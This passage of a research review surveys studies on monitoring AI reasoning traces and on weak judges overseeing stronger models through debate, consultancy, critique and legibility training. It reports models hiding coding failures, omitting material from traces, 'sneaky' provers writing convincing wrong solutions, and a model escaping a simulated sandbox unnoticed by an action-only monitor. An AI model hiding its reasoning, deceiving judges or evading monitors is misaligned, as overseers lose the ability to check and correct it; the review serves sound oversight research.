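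These models have 124 million parameters, far fewer than leading ones, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying the percentages to larger systems. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the model was trained only on valid traces and had no incentive to hide anything.

### Four properties that can come apart

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, divide the question of whether a trace is useful into four:

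- *Visibility*: can the overseer see the trace? Some providers show only a summary, which may leave out doubts and corrections.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness*: does the trace reflect the internal computation behind the answer?
- *Mechanistic localisability*: can researchers find a compact part of the network that controls the behaviour?
- *Behavioural monitorability*: can a particular monitor detect the behaviour more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always giving the most common verdict?

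In the first case study, three open models looked for security flaws in short programs. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the program, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. For one of the three open models, the jury's verdict matched the human reviewers' 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. Across all three open models, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

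One analysis concerned how programs in C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero. The model claimed that an extra zero in the middle would make the program reserve too little space for the text it then copied. But the functions that measure and copy text all stop at the first zero, so the copy can't be longer than the measured length. The jury unanimously accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it.

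Li and colleagues also found some evidence that the models' stated reasoning was connected to their answers. Removing an internal pattern linked to spotting a flaw changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. The difference is small, so the study doesn't establish that jurors misjudged a faithful trace. It does show that jurors can misjudge an argument even when they have all the information they need. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* makes the same distinction mathematically. For monitoring to work, the trace must contain information about the output, and the monitor must be able to extract it.

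The second case study used multiple-choice questions with a false claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option. For example, a model correctly answered that a passage by Pope Urban II was about pilgrimages, but switched to trade routes when told that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases by whether the claim had changed the model's answer. However, the monitor had the correct answers, which an overseer judging a new question would not have, and comparing them with the model's answers would have worked just as well without the trace.

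Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for this behaviour failed. In the cases Li and colleagues examined, 73% of traces mentioned the expert, but without a known mechanism to compare them with, nobody can tell whether those traces described the expert's influence accurately.

### Measuring what a trace reveals

Because faithfulness is hard to establish, much research measures monitorability instead. Guan, Wang and colleagues define this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's behaviour. Their suite has 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The suite includes three types of test. Intervention tests change something in the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer. In process tests, the monitor has to determine how the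 model worked, such as whether it used a certain theorem. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to determine something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

Scoring an intervention test has to allow for the chance that the model would have given the same answer anyway. Suppose a model calls a bridge safe in 20% of runs without the note about the mayor and in 80% of runs with it. The note must account for at least (80 − 20)/80, or 75%, of the "safe" verdicts in the runs that include it. If only 30% of the traces for those verdicts mention the note's influence, they disclose it in at most 30/75, or 40%, of the cases where it changed the verdict. The calculation applies to the whole set of runs and can't identify which particular verdicts the note changed.

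*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors given traces did better than monitors given only actions, and that longer traces were usually more informative. Most leading models of the time were fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives a reason to expect traces to be informative on hard problems. If a task needs more consecutive steps than a model can carry out without writing any down (its opaque serial depth), the model has to do some of the work in the trace. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only from habit, which further training could change.

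Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested whether models use the steps they write. The model tracks four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps, writing the full arrangement after each one. Xin changed one arrangement in the model's trace and let the model continue. For example, if the correct arrangement is B A C D, Xin might change it to C A B D. If the next instruction swaps boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on its written steps writes C A D B, while one that has kept track internally writes B A D C.

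The tests covered 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the Qwen3 family, answers followed the edit 16–18% of the time for the smallest models and 97–100% for the largest. Much of the difference arose because small models can't do the task reliably, but the trend remained on problems where a model's own steps had been correct before the edit. Without written steps, every model that could do the task could only guess once there were four or more swaps.

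Earlier experiments by Tamera Lanham and colleagues had found the opposite on many ordinary tasks, where larger models depended less on their traces. The two findings are consistent if larger models can do more of the ordinary tasks without writing anything. Xin's result makes step checks more valuable to an overseer on long serial tasks. The models returned to the correct arrangement after an edit at most 6% of the time, so a wrong step usually meant a wrong answer.

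An answer can depend on every written step and also on something the trace never mentions. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, showed this with the difficult task of diagnosing thyroid disease from symptoms, laboratory values and facts about the patient. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without a trace, so the trace could not be a justification for an answer it already had. In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

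The likely explanation is that different parts of the task need different amounts of work. A model might have to write down several steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but be able to take the patient's age or sex into account in a single pass through the network. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels:

1. The model can reach the answer without a trace.
2. It needs the trace to reach the answer.
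3. It needs the trace to take account of the particular factor that the monitor is looking for.
4. It has to devote several consecutive passes mainly to that factor.

Bürger and colleagues tested four open models and found monitoring failures at the first three levels. They expect monitoring to become reliable at the fourth level if the number of passes is large enough, but this is still a hypothesis. Scott Emmons and colleagues had earlier reported nearly perfect monitoring on tasks that required a trace. Bürger and colleagues think those tasks were probably at the fourth level.

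The unmentioned influence wasn't necessarily a mistake. Thyroid disease is more common in women, so sex can be a good reason for a diagnosis. But a doctor reading the trace would not know that sex had played a part. An overseer who can rerun the model could find out without the trace, by changing the patient's sex and comparing the answers. As with any check for omissions, though, the overseer must first think of that factor.

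### Evidence from 2026 that traces are revealing less

Two abilities could make traces less informative: control over what goes into them, and skill at solving problems without them.

As of March 2026, models appeared to have little control over what they wrote in their reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes more than 13,000 tasks that pair a question with an instruction about the trace, such as using only lower-case letters. Thirteen models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 5% of the time when asked to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Larger models had somewhat more control, but control decreased with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises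 tasks and is rewarded for success. One model's compliance score fell by more than a factor of ten during such training.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that control scores depend partly on whether a model can depart from its usual way of opening a trace. This makes low scores less reassuring, because a model that fails at the first sentence might have much more control later on. The study also found no consistent relationship between control and monitorability, which makes both high and low scores hard to interpret.

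By November, OpenAI's researchers had become more pessimistic. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control. This differs from the March result on reinforcement learning, so the effect probably depends on the training. They also find that models reason better without a trace when their base model has lower perplexity (predicts text more accurately), and that some architecture changes have the same effect. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that traces will become less useful to monitors as models become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. If that link holds, ordinary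 progress in training language models will weaken this form of oversight.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is the clearest example so far. It is much harder to monitor than its predecessors, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes a statement that the set of tasks it can complete without a trace "is greatly expanded". *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) discusses two possible causes of the drop in monitorability. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes and so need fewer written steps to correct them. Or Astra may use a looped design, as outsiders suspect, which applies the same layers repeatedly before producing each word.

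The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese report on its findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. This weakens the argument from necessity for a large class of tasks. The load calculation for the bridge would take such a student only a few minutes, so Astra might not need a trace to do it. The engineer could still check the written calculation as an argument, but would have less reason to believe that the model used it to reach its verdict.

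AISI also found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified material out of their traces when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave material out in ordinary use.

Losing traces would matter because monitors cannot always rely on actions alone. In one AISI test of a monitor that saw only actions, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out of the weakest simulated sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The Mythos model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

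These figures come from the AISI report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Training for monitorability

Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model for writing traces that are informative about its output. For each question, the model writes several traces, each followed by an answer. The reward depends on how probable an answer is after its own trace, compared with its average probability across all the traces.

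Suppose there are four traces, and one answer has a probability of 80% after its own trace and 20%, 10% and 10% after the others. The average is 30%, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), about 0.98, divided by the length of the answer. If the answer were equally probable after every trace, a reader could learn nothing about it from the trace, and the reward would be 0. The training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises changes in what the model outputs after a given trace, which discourages the model from giving words a private meaning.

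In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues applied the new training to a 120-billion-parameter model that they had already trained to write shorter traces. Another model rated the traces from 0 to 4 on whether they contained all the reasoning needed and whether a person could follow it. On difficult science questions, shortening had lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broad test of knowledge and 24% on competition mathematics. In a smaller model that had learned to hide failures in its coding work, the training raised the share of those failures that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, with few extra false alarms.

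A trace could in principle earn this reward by stating the answer without giving any reasons. The higher ratings suggest that the models did more than that, but they measure how complete and readable a trace looks to a judge. A trace for a thyroid diagnosis could get full marks for explaining the laboratory values and still omit the patient's sex. Anwar and colleagues do report that faithfulness improved alongside the gains, and that monitors became better at predicting unsafe behaviour even in models whose traces had not been degraded. They also accept that no training objective can guarantee a model won't learn to manipulate its traces.

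*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers can make reasoning traces more monitorable as a side effect. Very hard training tasks produced almost no gain, and at test time traces were consistently less monitorable on harder tasks, where an overseer most needs help.

The evidence so far shows that developers can repair moderate damage in open models. Nobody has shown that the same training would work on a model like Astra, or that it would keep up with the growing range of problems such models can solve without writing out their reasoning.

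### Traces and the six kinds of inference

None of these studies groups its results by the six kinds of inference. *Monitoring Monitorability* groups them by what the monitor has to predict, and Bürger and colleagues group theirs by that and by how much the task requires a trace. Puduppully and colleagues and Xin tested only deduction, using arithmetic and box-tracking tasks. Li and colleagues compare two subjects, security and general knowledge, each of which involves several kinds of inference. The hidden-rule games described earlier involve induction, but the researchers did not test whether the traces were faithful. What follows is therefore an inference from these results.

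A trace is most useful for deduction, because it can contain the whole argument. As models do more reasoning without traces, overseers lose little of their ability to check deductions, as long as the model can still write out a valid argument when asked.

When a model reasons by induction or intuition, the support for its conclusion comes largely from the cases it learned from, which are not in the trace. A model that looks at photographs of the deck and judges it sound might write that the cracks are narrow and the steel shows no rust. Both statements could be true and relevant even if the verdict depended on the colour of the concrete. In that case, checking the stated reasons would do little to help the engineer predict when the model is likely to be wrong, and its record on similar bridges would be a better guide.

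Heuristic inference falls in between. If a trace states a rule of thumb or default assumption, the engineer can question it, but a model can also use one without writing it down.

With abduction and analogy, the trace may be more useful as a record of what the model considered than as an argument. The final answer might present an overloaded lorry as the best explanation of the cracks, while the trace shows that the model also considered soil washed away by the river and dropped the idea without a good reason. Or the trace might show that the model looked at 30 similar bridges, of which three had passed a load test, and cited one of those three. Either would help with the omission check. But a trace that mentions no rival explanation is weak evidence that the model considered none, since the thyroid models regularly left out factors that had influenced their answers.

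## Experiments with weak judges on different kinds of task

A written argument, whether in a reasoning trace or a finished answer, protects an overseer only if the overseer can judge it. Researchers test how well weak judges do this by giving them questions whose answers the researchers already know. A stronger model, or a person with more information, argues for an answer, and the judge decides whether to believe it.

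### The usual design

Most of these questions offer two answers, one of them right, so guessing scores 50%. The judge lacks something needed to answer alone, such as a text, specialist knowledge or skill at reasoning. Researchers compare several arrangements:

- In *direct answering*, the judge answers without help.
- In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an answer and the judge may ask questions. Researchers usually make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the adviser defends whichever answer it thinks is right.
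- In *debate*, two advisers defend opposite answers.
- In *critique*, a model points out flaws in an answer and the judge decides whether they are real.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy. The county engineer reading a model's argument about the bridge is an example.

### Judges who have not read the story

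Parrish and colleagues (2022) tested debates of one or two turns between people and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more success with longer debates. Its questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Debaters could quote short passages, and the software marked each genuine quotation. Most participants belonged to New York University's debate team.

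Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. A lone adviser defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate no longer helped. Judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance. In consultancy, they did better when the lone GPT-4 adviser defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%), probably because GPT-4 was bad at lying.

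In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories and got better debates from language models.

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues made advisers more persuasive by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and using another model to pick the most convincing one. As the advisers became more persuasive, model judges became more accurate when two advisers debated, but less accurate when one argued alone. This supports the central claim behind debate, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, at least for questions about a story that both debaters can quote.

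### Missing information and missing skill

These results depend heavily on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. With verification, the judge can be sure that a quoted sentence is in the text, and the opposing debater can partly make up for omissions by quoting what the first debater left out.

Software can check a model's quotations against their source, but it has no similar way to check the model's reasoning. If a model quotes two inspection records to a county engineer as evidence that a bridge deck is sound, software can confirm that both are in the file but not that together they justify the conclusion.

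Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models judged, three of them weaker than it. The nine tasks, with 128 questions each, covered reading, logic, school mathematics, science, general knowledge and questions about images.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. On reading tasks where only the debaters had the article, debate also beat direct answering, except with the weakest judge. But judges did even better when they could read the article themselves.

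When judges had the same information as the debaters and differed from them only in ability, debate had mixed results. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were both moderately weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than alone, but Gemini Pro 1.0's difference could be due to chance. The weakest judge did better alone, as did a judge identical to the debaters, which had little to learn from them. On questions about images, judges did not do significantly better or worse with debate than alone.

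Consultancy is easy to beat when the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, since a judge who always believed it would score 50%. In open consultancy, the adviser chose the right answer to 84% of the questions that had no hidden article, so a judge who always believed it would score 84%. An overseer is useful in that setting only for catching the wrong answers in the other 16%. Kenton and colleagues found that judges caught few of these when the adviser argued alone. With an opponent present, judges caught many more but also rejected more right answers.

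### Judges who know what the model thinks

A judge who knows that a model is usually right may trust it too readily. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with questions on medicine, law and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. They told people that the model was usually but not always right.

In one study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to a model whose own answers were right 75% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so they would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time. But always accepting the model's answer would catch no errors, so a judge with a lower score may still be the better safeguard. Reading the model's arguments for both answers did not significantly change overall accuracy, but it helped people when the model was wrong.

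People rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one in 72 conversations. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer by itself. In 40, the person caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the answer by combining what it said. A model that lied consistently would be harder to catch in this way.

The other study gave 106 people more time and better sources. Each person answered 48 questions, and for each question they read GPT-4's answer and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Searching made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. A county engineer might do the same after confirming the span and the weight of the deck, although neither shows that the bridge can fail only by bending.

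Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. They averaged 73%, compared with 74% for the rest. Domain experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions would help. Ten more people, who never saw the model's answer, also averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 assisted participants. Ten people are too few to establish that people judge better without seeing a model's answer, but the result is a reason to let overseers form a view before they see it.

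Judges can also start with strong beliefs about a topic, which experiments using fictional stories rule out. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19. Both human and model judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, though the human judges were right only 70.1% of the time.

### Training a model to write checkable solutions

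Developers can also train the stronger model to write arguments that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call this ease of checking *legibility*. They first trained a model on school mathematics, rewarding it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was correct.

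They then trained the model against a much smaller verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns from earlier solutions, half of them wrong, to predict which are right.
2. The larger model practises two roles. As a helpful prover, it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns them for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples for the next round.

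By the end of training, the helpful solutions were about as easy for people to check as the model's original solutions, and more of them were right. But the model was less accurate than the one trained only for right answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Letting a model reason in any form and write a separate solution for the reader might avoid this loss.

The sneaky solutions became subtler. One set up the wrong equation from the words of the problem, a step that a proof assistant can't check. A pilot study suggested that people also found later sneaky solutions harder to catch, though its design had flaws.

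The method worked when the verifier was trained with about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's computation. With 1/10,000 of the prover's computation, training became unstable, perhaps because the verifier was too weak to check anything. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were hard to read, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. The method also needs problems with known answers, so it can't directly train a model to write legible forecasts for 2040.

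Anwar and colleagues introduced training for monitorability in 2026, with a related aim. Their training rewards reasoning traces for revealing what the model will conclude, rather than for making the conclusion easy to check.

### Finding the error

A judge may reject a flawed argument for the wrong reason. In debate, a critic who senses a flaw but points to the wrong step gives the judge nothing useful to check. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models to decide whether an argument was flawed and then describe the flaw that experts had identified. For law, surgery and Lojban, the models did this one sentence at a time.

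The table gives the best model's score in each subject. The F1 score for the first task combines the share of accepted arguments that are correct with the share of correct arguments that the model accepts. A perfect score is 1, and a model that accepts every argument scores 0.67 when half of them are correct.

| Subject | Spotting flawed arguments (F1) | Naming the flaw, best model | Naming the flaw, human experts |
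|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | 69% | not tested |
| University mathematics | 0.87 | 87% | not tested |
| Arguments about computer code | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |

OpenAI's o3 led in medicine, science and code, and was the only model to match the experts at naming flaws in Lojban. Anthropic's Claude models did well at naming flaws in law, where GPT-4o and the smaller o3-mini did very poorly. On science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at detecting whether a solution was flawed, but worse at naming the flaw. An overseer who tested a critic only on detecting flaws could therefore overestimate how much the critic would help a judge.

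Arguments that reached the right verdict for a wrong reason were the hardest to check. In a set of such arguments about code, the best model named the flaw 40% of the time and human experts did so 26% of the time. The experts often disagreed about these arguments, so some of the flaws may be ambiguous. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, so current ones would probably do better. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model to decide whether two descriptions of a flaw matched, which may have favoured some styles of answer.

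### Measuring a second model's surprise

A cheaper check needs no argument at all. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. The second model doesn't write anything. The researchers measure how likely it considered each token of the answer, and combine these probabilities into a surprise score:

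exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*),

where *T* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability of each. If the answer is a single token that the checker gave a 50% chance, the score is 2. If the checker gave it a 2% chance, the score is 50, which suggests a mistake.

The test of the score measured how often a random wrong answer gets a higher score than a random right one, which would be 50% by chance. On multiple-choice knowledge questions the average was 73%, compared with 59% for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. The score is useful because a model that is confidently wrong shows little uncertainty, so a measure of its uncertainty can miss the error.

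The value of a stronger checker depended on the task. On knowledge questions, a checker's advantage in accuracy was almost unrelated to how well its surprise revealed mistakes. Some of the best results came from models of similar size but different families, which tend to make different mistakes. On trivia questions, where the model had to recall or retrieve a fact, a larger advantage helped. Checkers much more accurate than the answering model averaged 78%, and those with a small advantage averaged 59%.

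On school arithmetic, Gorbett and Jana found no clear trend, and surprise detected mistakes only modestly (62%). Having the checker solve the problem and compare answers worked far better, at 90%, but a weak overseer may not be able to solve the problem.

The experiment used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and no checker was less accurate than the model it checked. It therefore supports using a different model of similar ability as a second opinion, but doesn't show that a weaker checker's surprise is informative.

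### Predicting success as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight will fare as models pull further ahead of their overseers. They set models against each other in four games and gave each model separate Elo ratings as overseer and as adversary. Elo ratings come from chess. An overseer rated *G* should beat an adversary rated *H* with probability

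1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

so equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point disadvantage gives about 9%.

They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The fitted curves have up to three parts. Skill at a game stays flat while a model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once greater general ability no longer helps.

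| Game | The overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Predicted success when the adversary is 400 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose between two debaters | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

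Debate appears far ahead, but a judge who guesses wins half the time, while guessing almost never wins the other games.

The predictions imply that working through intermediate models, each of which supervises a slightly stronger one, helps only when the task already favours the overseer. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an adversary of equal ability. Against an adversary 400 points more capable, the overseer wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. If the game favours neither side, direct oversight succeeds 9% of the time, and adding the intermediate model lowers this to 6%.

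These figures are rough because they extend straight lines fitted to a few simplified games. In Backdoor Code, stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, but those backdoors were no harder to spot. Recchia and colleagues also point out, in their study of confirmation bias, that stronger judges were not given harder debate questions. Stronger judges may have won because they already knew the answers, which would not help them on questions beyond their ability.

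### Results by kind of inference

The table below groups the studies' tasks by kind of inference. The studies did not group them this way, and the grouping is loose because many tasks mix several kinds. Questions about stories appear under abduction because the reader often has to decide which answer best explains what the characters do. A dash marks a combination that none of the studies tested directly.

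| Kind of reasoning | Consultancy and debate | Naming a flaw | Training for legibility | A second model's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Logic and mathematics: debate beats consultancy, with little or no gain over judging alone | Mathematics 87%, code 77% | School mathematics: easier to check, but less accurate than training for answers alone | School arithmetic: 62% |
| Induction | – | – | – | – |
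| Heuristic inference | – | – | – | – |
| Abduction | Stories, human judges and strong debaters: 84–88% with debate, 74–78% with consultancy | Clinical medicine 80% | – | – |
| Analogy | – | – | – | – |
| Intuition | – | – | – | – |
| Recall of facts (not an inference) | General knowledge: same pattern as deduction | – | – | Knowledge questions: 73% |

The law questions may involve some analogy, but the published scores don't separate it from applying a stated rule.

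Debate scores were higher for abduction than for deduction, but the story experiments gave judges verified quotations, and the logic and mathematics tasks had no equivalent. The higher scores therefore do not show that abduction is easier to oversee. A fair comparison would give the same judges the same sort of help on both kinds of reasoning.

### What the experiments leave out

The empty rows are partly a result of the method. Researchers need an answer key to score a judge, so they choose questions that somebody has already settled by reading, calculating or asking experts. This usually excludes predictions for 2040 and unexplained hunches about untested bridges.

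Researchers could fill some of the gaps with questions whose answers are now known. A judge could hear two models debate forecasts whose outcomes became known after the models' training ended, or heuristic arguments for conjectures that AI systems proved or refuted in 2026. They would have to make sure that neither the judge nor the debaters had seen the outcome.

Offering two answers also makes abduction easier than it is in practice, because one of the two is always true. A judge could score 88% on two-answer questions and still be unable to tell when both debaters have left out the true explanation, such as the soil washed away from under the county's bridge.

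Results also depend on how well the stronger model argues. GPT-4 was bad at lying in 2023, and developers had trained most of the models in these experiments to be honest. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models persuaded people of truths and falsehoods equally well when the people had little confidence in their own view. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor safeguard, since 45% of the answers people initially gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

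Truth also had a smaller advantage when models did the persuading than when people did, possibly because the models were more persuasive in general. If so, the advantage may shrink further as models improve. In these conversations, no opponent answered the model. In the debates that Khan and colleagues used to measure judges' accuracy, each debater faced an equally persuasive copy of itself, so the results don't show what would happen if the dishonest debater were more persuasive.
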